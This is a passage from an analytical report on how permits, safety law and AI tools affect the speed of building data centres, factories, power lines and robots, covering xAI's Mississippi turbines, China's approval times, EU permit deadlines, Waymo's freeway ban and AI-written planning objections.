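Taxes as well as permits affect where companies build data centres. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes countries competing for them with tax breaks, including one tax holiday that runs until 2047, and warns of "a race to the bottom". A campus abroad is therefore not clear evidence that permits at home were too slow.

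Governments also have reasons to want data centres at home. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* calls them essential for protecting sensitive data and withstanding global shocks. Location matters less for ordinary AI work, because a data centre sends its output over cables, while robots and electrical transformers have to be shipped across borders and their buyers may pay tariffs.

### xAI's turbines

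Generating power on site avoids the grid queue, and usually NEPA too. That leaves the air permit, which xAI did without at first.

xAI ran portable turbines at its first Memphis data centre, and the county approved a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The NAACP and another group appealed, but a county board dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning that nothing was left to decide, by six votes to one that December. The date comes from *Primary documents*, an unsigned online timeline of the dispute.

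For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months, which made them mobile and temporary. "Mobile, temporary, portable, whatever you want to call them, turbines need air permits," a lawyer for the NAACP responded, according to DeSoto County News.

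| Date | Event at Southaven |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | xAI starts installing and running turbines, according to the lawsuit |
| 18 December 2025 | 27 turbines on site |
| January 2026 | Federal regulators confirm that large turbines of this kind need permits |
| 10 March 2026 | State board approves a permit for 41 permanent turbines |
| 14 April 2026 | NAACP sues over the 27 turbines |
| June 2026 | 57 turbines |
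| 30 October 2026 | Judge refuses to dismiss the suit |

The start date comes from Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*, the December and March entries come from the unsigned timeline, and the January ruling comes from Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* (2026). The count of 57 is from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts and, by the NAACP's estimate, emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a main cause of smog (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

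The Justice Department, the Pentagon's chief AI officer and Mississippi's governor all asked the court to dismiss the case against xAI. On 19 October the court held that the Justice Department had no right to end a citizens' suit on its own (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). By 24 October the department had filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it does have this right (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). Six days later Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. Brown accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise, but held that the state's view did not bind the court.

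xAI gained at least seven months, the time between starting the first turbines and getting the permit for the permanent ones. It gained more in practice, because the permanent turbines still had to go in after the permit arrived. Compared with waiting years for a large grid connection, the saving could be several years.

The fine may cost less than the delay would have. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated the whole plant as one violation from 1 August 2025 to the October ruling, the maximum would be about $57 million. If it treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation from 18 December, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion. At Paducah's cost of roughly $55 billion per gigawatt, 495 megawatts would support about $27 billion of buildings and equipment. If those assets lost a fifth of their value each year, seven idle months would cost over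 $3 billion. A company making that calculation would run the turbines and risk the fine. A shutdown order, which the NAACP requested in May 2026, would be a much greater threat.

Other builders will find this harder to copy because the January decision and the October ruling both weaken the argument that a turbine on a trailer needs no permit. A developer can still apply for a permit, and the Clean Air Act gives regulators a year to decide on a complete application for a large new plant.

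### Would these routes work for a whole economy?

Each route depends on something scarce, and for federal land it is staff and well-placed sites. The Energy Department dropped Oak Ridge to finish two leases, while companies are developing thousands of data centres. Shared studies, such as the ten-year wildlife consultation, could let agencies do more with the same staff, but someone must still negotiate each lease. The federal government owns more than a quarter of the country's land, but most of it is in the West and Alaska, often far from workers and large power lines.

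If hundreds of developers left the grid queue to build their own gas plants, they would have to join the queue for turbines, which is already years long. AI might speed up turbine production, but the Clean Air Act also limits how much pollution new plants can add in one area. Each plant leaves less room for the next, so the law would cap how much gas power developers could build there. Priority access to the grid in a special zone has the same weakness as wartime priority ratings, because it gives no advantage once everyone has it.

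Trump's order also covers only part of an industrial buildout. A large transformer or turbine factory that supplies data centres can qualify, but a robot factory, steelworks or mine generally cannot. Those projects would still need ordinary approval unless officials or Congress widened the rules.

If these routes saved 18 months for every project that used them and covered 10% of new industrial capacity, the average saving across the economy would be less than two months. At 30%, it would be about five months. AI data centres could plausibly reach the higher share, since a few very large campuses hold much of the computing power. The factories and mines that an industrial explosion needs would probably stay well below 10%.

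## How fast are large projects approved in China, the United States and Europe?

China took a power line of about 1,060 miles from national plan to operation in about five years. Shorter lines in the United States and Germany take 15 years or more. For chip factories, China is probably no more than 16 months faster than the United States, and about half of that difference arises after construction begins.

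### Power lines

| Line | Length (miles) | Time before construction | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan to Jiangxi, China | About 1,060 | About 3 years (2016–2019) | About 2 years |
| SunZia, United States | 550 | 15 years (2008–2023) | About 3 years, as planned |
| SuedLink, Germany | About 430 | 10 years (2013–2023) | About 5 years, as planned |

The starting points differ slightly, because the Chinese line is timed from its listing in a five-year plan, SunZia from its developers' application, and SuedLink from the law that declared it necessary. SuedLink lost time after 2015, when the German parliament responded to protests by favouring underground cables and planners had to redraw the route.

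The Chinese line also met opposition. According to Dialogue Earth, Jiangxi, the province due to receive the power, was opening coal plants and wanted to delay the line until after 2025. The central government went ahead, and the line was carrying power by mid-2021. Missouri, by contrast, was able to delay Grain Belt Express for nearly four years.

China's ultrahigh-voltage lines, which carry very large amounts of power over long distances, progress quickly only when the central government wants them. In 2017 the chairman of State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of the network, complained of too little investment and expected few new projects the next year. The authorities then ordered faster building, according to Caixin Global's *China to Speed Up Construction of Ultrahigh Voltage Power Lines* (2018). By April 2024 China had 38 of these lines, according to All About Industries.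 Some American power lines of a few hundred miles have waited as long as 17 years for permits, according to Oman Observer's *How China powers its electric cars and high-speed trains*.

### Chip and car factories

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, measured how long 635 new chip factories took from the start of construction to production, so the figures leave out time spent getting permits before construction.

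| Place | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |

An industry speaker quoted in Semiconductor Digest said that going from permitting and design to the first wafers takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. Subtracting VerWey's construction times leaves about eight months before construction in the United States and 11 in Europe. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different sets of factories.

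Tesla has built similar car plants under all three legal systems. Its Shanghai plant opened 14 months after Tesla acquired the land in October 2018. Its Texas plant opened 21 months after Tesla announced the site, and its plant near Berlin took 28 months. Tesla waited 26 months for its final German permit, but it built the factory while it waited, under provisional approvals and at the risk of having to tear it down. The long approval therefore delayed the plant by at most seven months compared with Texas. The pandemic also slowed both Western plants.

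### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is a useful test because companies have built the same reactor designs in different countries. The first AP1000, an American design, took a little over nine years to build at Sanmen in China. The first one in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, took a little over ten, after a licence review of about four years. China now usually builds reactors of familiar designs in five to seven years, so its lead seems to come more from experience than from lighter regulation.

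By contrast, China built a French-designed EPR reactor at Taishan in nine years, while the one at Flamanville in France took 17. Part of that delay was regulatory, because the French safety authority made the operator repair faulty welds.

### Why Chinese approvals are quick

The Chinese state owns urban land, and village collectives own most rural land. The government can expropriate rural land and grant a builder the right to use it, so one farmer can't hold out for a share of a power line's value. Until 2020 the law tied compensation to the land's farm output, which was usually worth far less than the land's value as a factory site.

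In China, planners decide whether a project is needed before the builder seeks approval. Provincial power development plans are part of the process for grid projects, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). State-owned companies then build the lines, and the government can tell them to accept a poor return. Since 2021, a power company whose grid connection is late has been allowed to build the connection and then sell it to the grid company.

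Local officials in China have long won promotion partly by delivering growth, so they have a personal reason to open factories early. Residents can sue them, but the judges answer to the same Communist Party leadership, and a suit rarely stops construction. Environmental rules were also weak for years. Until 2016, a company that started building without an approved environmental study risked a fine of at most 200,000 yuan, about $30,000.

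### What the speed costs

The Three Gorges Dam displaced more than 1.2 million people. Fast approval has also led to waste. In late 2014 China's central government let provinces approve coal plants themselves, and they approved far more than the country needed. By January 2017 the central government was cancelling or postponing about 100 of them, some already under construction. Dialogue Earth reports that some of the big power lines also earned grid companies less than they had hoped.

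In China, protests sometimes stop or change projects, as courts do elsewhere. In 2007, marches in Xiamen persuaded officials to move a planned chemical plant to a less populated site in the same province, where it caught fire after an explosion in 2015. A slow review can be worthwhile if it stops a dangerous plant or an unneeded power station.

### Europe's permit deadlines

The European Union has tried to speed up approvals by setting deadlines. The main ones come from a 2023 revision of its renewable energy directive and from the Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, which covers factories for technologies such as batteries and solar panels.

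| Project | Time limit for permits |
|---|---|
| Wind or solar on land, in an "acceleration area" | 12 months |
| Wind or solar on land, elsewhere | 24 months |
| Clean-technology factory | 12 to 18 months |
| Clean-technology factory with "strategic" status | 9 to 12 months |
| Data centre in an acceleration zone (proposed) | 12 months |

These time limits start only when the application is complete, and a project generally does not get its permit automatically if the authority misses the deadline. Neither law sets a deadline for robot factories.

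The directive also presumes that renewable projects are in the "overriding public interest". EU law normally forbids a project that would seriously harm a protected habitat unless there is no alternative and an overriding public interest justifies the harm. Under the presumption, developers don't have to prove that interest for each project, but they must still look for alternatives and make up for the damage. Germany adopted a similar rule in 2022 and approved about 14 gigawatts of onshore wind in 2024, nearly twice as much as in 2023. It had also ordered its states to set aside more land for turbines, so the presumption can't explain the whole increase.

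For AI, the main proposal is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Countries where companies are building data centres would have to name at least one acceleration zone within six months of the law taking effect. The government would do the environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a single "baseline permit". A developer would need only the permits specific to its own installation, and the process for these would be limited to 12 months. The same limit would apply to strategic projects outside the zones, according to Euronews (2026).

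No developer can use these rules yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as in progress on 18 November. The zones it would create depend on a second proposed law, on faster environmental assessments. The Parliament adopted its position on that law by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. It must now negotiate with the member states. If both laws took effect in mid-2027, countries would have until the end of that year to name their zones, and the first permits might come in late 2028.

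The proposal does little to overcome local refusal, because planning authorities would only have to "consider" including data centres in their plans. Salvatore d'Ambrosio, writing for AI Policy Bulletin (2026), wants lawmakers to give towns a say and a share of the benefits, to avoid a backlash like the one in the United States.

Power supply may improve sooner, because the EU reached a provisional deal in November on faster permits for grids, renewables and storage (Mishra, 2026, *EU Council and Parliament to speed up energy project permits*).

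### Germany's suspended reviews and the Wilhelmshaven terminal

Germany has gone further than deadlines once. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany needed to replace Russian pipeline gas with liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022), the text of the resulting law, names the projects that qualified and declares them urgently needed. It changed the procedure in four main ways:

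- Authorities skipped the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals and their pipelines if faster approval could help with the gas crisis.
- The public had one week to inspect the plans instead of four, and one more week to object instead of two, as Holznagel, in *Die Beschleunigung des LNG-Ausbaus*, sets out.
- Builders could start before their application was complete and before the public had commented, if approval looked likely.
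- Officials could wait up to two years after approval to decide how the builder must make up for damage to nature.

Chancellor Olaf Scholz approved the LNG projects on 27 February 2022, according to DW (2022), and opened the Wilhelmshaven terminal on 17 December, less than ten months later. The German Federal Government's *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed* claims "less than 200 days from planning to commissioning". That is close to the 194 days the port company gave for the jetty alone, according to LNG Prime's *Germany's first LNG jetty completed in Wilhelmshaven*. The jetty was completed in mid-November, so the 194 days would have begun in early May, about four weeks before the law took effect. The law probably helped more with the 26-kilometre pipeline, which builders finished in five months.

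Wilhelmshaven was also an unusually easy project. Builders extended an existing cargo pier and didn't need to build a processing plant, because a chartered ship turns the liquid back into gas. Planners had considered the site since the 1970s, and the energy company Uniper shelved the project in 2020 because of market conditions, according to The National's *Germany ready for winter with 'speedy' new gas terminal tapping global market* (2022). The lack of customers had held the project back as much as the lack of a permit.

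Other projects under the same law have taken much longer. A second floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven opened only in May 2025, according to Deutsche Energy Terminal's *DET successfully commissions innovative LNG terminal* (2025). S&P Global reports that Germany's land-based terminal, which still needed an environmental assessment, is due in 2027. A government that wanted to build data centres as quickly as the first Wilhelmshaven terminal would need equipment as ready to use as that terminal's ship.

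The waiver remains legally disputed. Ziehm (2023), in an opinion published by the environmental group DUH, argues that much of the law, including the waiver, breaches EU law. EU rules do allow exemptions for particular projects in exceptional cases. Most of the law's special procedures lapsed on 30 June 2025, after three years, whereas an American president can renew an emergency indefinitely.

### How much of China's speed comes from law?

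For power lines, law and politics probably explain most of the gap. SunZia waited 12 years longer than the Sichuan line for construction to start, but its construction was planned to take only about a year longer. SunZia's developer spent some of those 12 years finding customers, which a state-owned grid company does not need to do.

Law probably explains less than half of the gap between American and Chinese completion times for chip factories. An American factory takes about 38 months to approve and build, while a Chinese one takes 22 months to build, not counting approvals. Even if Chinese approvals took no time, slower construction would account for eight months of the 16-month gap. Some construction delays are legal too, such as permits for particular chemicals, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have independent courts and build faster than China on average.

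The United States once built faster. Its chip factories took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s, when NEPA and the main pollution laws were already in force. The number of new American chip factories fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while China's rose from 14 to 95. Contractors and suppliers get better at building factories when they build dozens of them. Most of China's large advanced factories belong to foreign companies, so the speed of construction does not depend on Chinese management.

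### Where would a very fast ramp start?

Suppose robot output could double only when a new generation of factories opened. The table uses construction times from Denain and Rivière's ranges, nine months in China and two years in the West, and adds an assumed approval time of three months in China and six months in the West.

| Illustrative case | Years per generation | Output after five years, as a multiple |
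|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 32 |
| West | 2.5 | 4 |
| West with Chinese approval times | 2.25 | 4.7 |
| West with Chinese construction times | 1.25 | 16 |

Faster approval alone would barely help the West in this example, though it would matter more if AI cut construction times. Each permit delays only one plant, but a wait that recurs with every generation of factories permanently limits how fast industry can grow. The example overstates the gap because companies can convert or expand existing plants with fewer approvals.

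Governments are already competing on speed. In October 2026 Britain paired simpler planning for data centres with incentives for local communities (Woollacott 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). But matching China's permit times would not give Britain the suppliers or experienced builders that China has.

The AI and the factories could be in different countries. American companies have the strongest AI models, and US export rules limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy, so the best systems for running factories may come from the United States. If those systems were available in China, or if Chinese models were good enough, the factories could multiply there first. There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that China would lead a very fast increase in robot production, mainly because it already has the suppliers and builders.

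## Do safety rules for robots and autonomous machines slow automated production?

Safety law does little to slow a factory that keeps its robots behind fences, but it slows robots much more when they share a road, building site or workshop with people. Expanding production quickly requires robots in all of these places, because it involves building factories and moving goods between them.

### Approval before use, or penalties after harm

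Governments control dangerous machines in two main ways. Under approval before use, a regulator or an independent tester must be satisfied that a design is safe before anyone may sell or run it. Under liability and enforcement, the maker can start at once but risks lawsuits, fines or a recall if the machine proves dangerous. Many products face both. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the federal road-safety agency can order a recall later, but California also requires a company to get permits before it runs driverless cars.

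Safety approval usually applies to a design, whereas a building permit applies to one site. A robot maker that waits six months for approval can then make a million copies without further approval. The wait matters more if the design keeps changing. If AI systems redesigned the robot every three months, a six-month approval would leave the factory making a model two generations old.

Enforcing safety rules only after harm occurs lets production start sooner but can stop it without warning. Robots of one model run the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them, and a single recall can cover the whole fleet.

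Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, find gaps in both approaches for AI-controlled robots. They warn that relying strictly on product liability could deter makers, who can't predict how courts will apply old law to autonomous machines. They also think it unrealistic to expect existing laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to judge such robots, but they still want governments to make certification compulsory. In Britain, a 2024 law settles the liability question for cars, at least on paper, by making an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself.

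### Factory robots in the United States

No US agency approves a factory robot in advance, although its electrical equipment generally needs a recognised laboratory's approval. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the employer, not the robot's maker, and has no standard specifically for robots. An employer must protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, guard dangerous moving parts, and shut off and lock the power before anyone services a machine.

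In June 2016 Regina Elsea, who worked at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama, entered a robot's cell to clear a fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA proposed fines of about $2.5 million for the company and two staffing agencies, and in 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. The fence around the cell had not failed, but workers had to go inside it to clear faults.

Most of the technical detail comes from ISO 10218, an international standard for industrial robots that was revised in 2025. Companies follow it voluntarily in the United States, but OSHA can use it as evidence that an industry knew about a hazard. The revision incorporated previously separate guidance on robots that work near people. Such robots can use sensors to slow or stop as someone approaches, or move gently enough that contact should not injure anyone.

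The first method depends on a protective distance, which in simplified form is

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

plus allowances for sensor error and reach. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and a robot arm moving at 2 metres per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop. The distance is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4 metres. At a quarter of that speed, with the same braking, it falls to about 0.4 metres.

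The slower speed reduces output. If a job takes ten seconds and the arm is moving for six of them, running at a quarter speed stretches the job to 28 seconds, and the robot makes about a third as much. A robot behind a fence can work at full speed all day.

### Robots that walk

Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. The International Organization for Standardization is still drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

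Walking robots are legal without the standard, and a company can buy humanoids now and keep them in areas closed to people, as warehouse operators did with early models. But much of the reason to buy a humanoid is that it could take over a job in a workplace designed for people, and keeping it in a closed area gives that up. Large buyers may also wait for the standard because without it they have little to show a court in their defense after an accident.

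### Europe's Machinery Regulation

The European Union regulates the machine itself. Its Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and, unlike the directive, applies directly in member states (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). A machine must comply before anyone sells it or puts it into service, so the regulation would also cover a company that built robots only for its own factories. Machines placed on the market before 20 January 2027 need to meet only the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

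Makers can assess most machines themselves, and only listed types may need outside testing (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact*, 2026). Outside testing is compulsory for some listed types, while makers of the others can skip it by following an official standard that covers the relevant risks. The compulsory list includes machine-learning systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that perform a safety function. Lawyers disagree about how much that covers, but it could include camera software that stops a robot when it detects a person, which a robot behind a fence doesn't need.

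Perlo and colleagues point out that a machine also may not act beyond its defined task and movement space. That rule is easy to meet for a welding robot but hard for a general-purpose humanoid, because buyers want it for tasks that nobody has defined yet. A software change that the maker did not plan for can also require a new assessment if it creates a new hazard. Such assessments would burden a company whose AI kept improving its robots.

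In July 2026 the EU changed how the Machinery Regulation treats AI but kept its start date. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and incident reporting, will move into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, so in principle a maker will not need two assessments. The British government expects few of today's machines to count as high-risk. Machine makers are more worried about the new cybersecurity duties. In its *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), CECIMO asks the EU to postpone these duties to December 2027, when a separate cybersecurity law takes full effect, because firms can't find enough experts to comply twice.

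### What a fence can and cannot solve

| Where the robot works | Main safety rules | Likely effect on a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory with nobody inside | Guards, and power locked off during repairs | Small design cost |
| Workshop shared with people | Limits on distance, speed or force | Less output per robot |
| Building site | Site safety rules, certified operators for most cranes | Limits on which tasks robots can do |
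| Public road | Permits, traffic law, recalls | A delay at first, then possible halts |

Workplace safety law protects workers, so it imposes few duties on a factory that has none. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has long run some production without staff for weeks at a time, using robots to build robots. Designers can plan safety fences and sensors while the factory is being built, so this work rarely delays completion.

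A building site changes every day, and several employers' crews share it. US rules generally require a certified operator for a construction crane and were not written for a crane that operates itself. Suppose a factory takes 24 months to build and robots could do any of the work twice as fast. If safety rules confined the robots to areas without people, and half the work was in those areas, construction would take 18 months. It would take 12 if robots could work everywhere, and the extra six months would recur with every new generation of factories.

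### Waymo's safety record

Driverless cars provide the best data on autonomous machines operating among the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its mileage and crash figures. The table compares Waymo's own analysis with IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by an American road-safety institute that insurers fund.

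| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |
| All crashes a person would normally report to police | – | 68% fewer |

Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS found that results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates that exclude freeway driving, so it provides little evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways.

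### From approval to restriction

California calls its rules for driverless vehicles the most comprehensive in the country. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes the current rules. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. It must cover 50,000 miles in each test phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a documented argument that the vehicle is safe.

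Twenty trucks each driving 500 miles a day would cover 500,000 miles in 50 days, but waiting for agencies can take longer. The department approved Waymo's expansion to new areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, did not approve the accompanying passenger safety plan until 14 August 2026, nearly nine months later (CPUC (2026)). The plan dates from January, so the commission had it for at most seven and a half of those months.

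Even so, California accounts for 55% of Waymo's driverless miles. The company is based there and the state's cities are large, but the permit requirements did not stop it from operating there.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| April–May 2026 | Cars enter freeway construction zones in 13 incidents |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars and takes them off freeways until an update |
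| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 20 November | Waymo announces two recalls |

*Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes the spring incidents and the June recall. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. State officials called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because workers were in the closures, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets as well. It says the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

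Waymo's November recalls concern closed freeway lanes and traffic that police direct by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and one still had no final fix on 30 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

California acted before anyone was hurt, and it restricted every car because they all run the same software. A human driver who strayed into a closure would get a ticket, but other drivers would not be restricted. California did not restrict Waymo's city service, however. Since April, the state's rules have explicitly allowed targeted restrictions by location, speed, weather or fleet size.

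California's freeway ban on Waymo has no end date. To end it, Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, but it can keep testing on freeways with a specialist on board, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides there, so longer testing would not necessarily have caught the problem.

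### Do the rules delay safer machines?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them causes injuries. In an earlier update, when its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, keeping the fleet off the road for a year would mean about 46 more such crashes. The head of an association of state highway-safety officials complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers. The same argument applies to building sites, since about a thousand American construction workers die on the job each year. A rule that kept a safe robot off a site would leave a worker in danger.

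The argument for caution is that an early accident could delay the machines more than safety rules would. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, saying the company had misrepresented the car's safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, a far greater loss to Cruise than a few months of extra testing would have been.

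But the accident ended only one company's service, and Waymo kept growing. This suggests that regulators and the public can tell a careful company from a careless one if they have the data. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Robots on building sites have no comparable public record. If a humanoid killed a builder, other makers would struggle to prove that their machines were safer, and officials might halt all humanoids on building sites.

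These arguments will apply next to trucks, which matter more to industry than taxis do. Until April 2026 California banned driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. In August the Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued to overturn the rules that lifted the ban, arguing that the state had not properly studied the dangers. Opponents can therefore sue over a permit system before it has approved anything. Freeway restrictions would also hurt trucks more than taxis, because a taxi can cross town more slowly on other roads, while a long-distance truck can hardly work without freeways.

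## Would capable AI reduce legal friction or multiply it?

Much of the work behind a permit or a lawsuit is reading and writing, which AI does quickly and cheaply. Builders and agencies can use it to finish sooner, but their opponents can use it to object and sue more often. The net effect on speed depends on how much of a delay is paperwork and how much is waiting for the right season, a deadline or a decision.

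### Six parts of a legal delay

Consultants and agency staff must prepare documents, such as an application or an environmental study, which officials then read along with any public comments. AI could eventually cut both steps from months to days, apart from the time people spend checking its work.

AI can hardly shorten fixed waiting periods, because the law sets their length. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) cites the 45 days that the central NEPA regulations gave the public to comment on a draft impact statement. Agencies now write their own procedures, but reading documents faster still doesn't shorten a fixed comment period.

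Field surveys depend on the seasons. In much of the eastern United States, biologists look for endangered bats in summer, when the animals roost in trees, so a developer who misses one summer may have to wait for the next. AI can sort a survey's sound recordings overnight, but it could avoid that wait only by finding a recent survey nearby that the agency would accept instead.

Queues form wherever a person with legal authority, such as a permit officer or a judge, has to decide. AI can shorten these queues by preparing cases or lengthen them by adding cases.

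Political refusal has the least to do with paperwork. A better-written application is unlikely to persuade a town that rejects a data centre over noise or electricity bills, although AI might help the developer find a more willing town.

### What AI saves the agencies

The US government's main project of this kind is PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an Energy Department research centre, began in 2023. The savings below come from a PNNL slide presentation, also titled *PermitAI*.

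| Task | Time saved in tests |
|---|---|
| Researching earlier NEPA reviews | About 50% |
| Sorting public comments | 94% on average |
| Drafting sections of an impact statement | Up to about 15% |

The comment tool splits each letter into separate points and groups them by subject, processing more than 2,500 comments an hour. In over ten real cases from four agencies, it sorted comments much as human experts did. Officials still have to answer the comments, and the 94% figure does not include that work.

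The drafting figure comes from a test that OpenAI (2026) ran with PNNL. Nineteen experts wrote 102 tasks, based on published impact statements, for AI agents that can open files, look up facts and revise their own drafts. The experts estimated that the agents could save one to five hours on each subsection. The agents were given the right source documents, which agency staff often have to find, and OpenAI warns that models may not flag outdated or inconsistent sources unless told to. But the test used models like GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so today's models would probably save more time.

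OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks". PNNL's test results do not support that yet. If drafting takes half of a typical 2.2-year review, cutting drafting time by 15% would save about two months. PNNL also measured hours of work in tests, not when agencies issued permits. It is looking for commercial partners for PermitAI, so it has an interest in good results.

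There are fewer good measurements of automated plan checks, in which software compares a building's drawings with rules on things like height and distance from the street. Los Angeles began using such software in 2025 to help people rebuild after that January's wildfires. In Britain, Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) describes a tool that handles responses to planning consultations and is "already saving planners a substantial amount of time". English councils are due to test a Google tool that helps process planning applications, according to Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors.

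### Objections by the hundred

Opponents have similar tools. Planning Portal's *AI Tools are assisting local planning objectors* (2025) describes services that scan applications for policy breaches and write objection letters and speeches. A couple in Kent built one of them, Objector, after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a proposed mosque. Objector costs £45 a time and ranks each ground for objection as high, medium or low impact, according to Briefly's *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt, experts warn*.

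One resident sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written by AI, against an application for new homes in the English Midlands. They included a 160-page "report", full of errors, that attacked the developer's 35-page transport statement, according to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*. A planning lawyer quoted by Briefly has seen objections citing court cases and appeal decisions that do not exist.

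These are individual cases, and nobody has published a national count of AI-written objections. Even a bad objection takes up officials' time. Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?* points out that officials must log and assess every objection, and answer those that raise a relevant planning issue. But it also notes that developers have long been able to hire consultants and lawyers while residents struggled with the technical language.

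An official can often answer 500 emails with three replies if they all make the same three points, and sorting software makes the repetition easy to spot. Objections that each raise a different, plausible problem with the site are much harder to deal with, and better AI will produce more of them. In the United States, BAAJA already gives groups a reason to comment on every issue they might sue over, and AI lets them do so at almost no cost. One of PNNL's own tools, EngageNEPA, may also help these groups by showing the public where it can comment on federal projects.

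### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best figures on lawsuits cover people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer. The counts below exclude prisoners and come from research by Shah and Levy, as reported in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

| Year | Federal suits filed without a lawyer | Multiple of the 2005–2022 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | About 23,000 | 1.0 |
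| 2023 | 27,370 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 1.8 |

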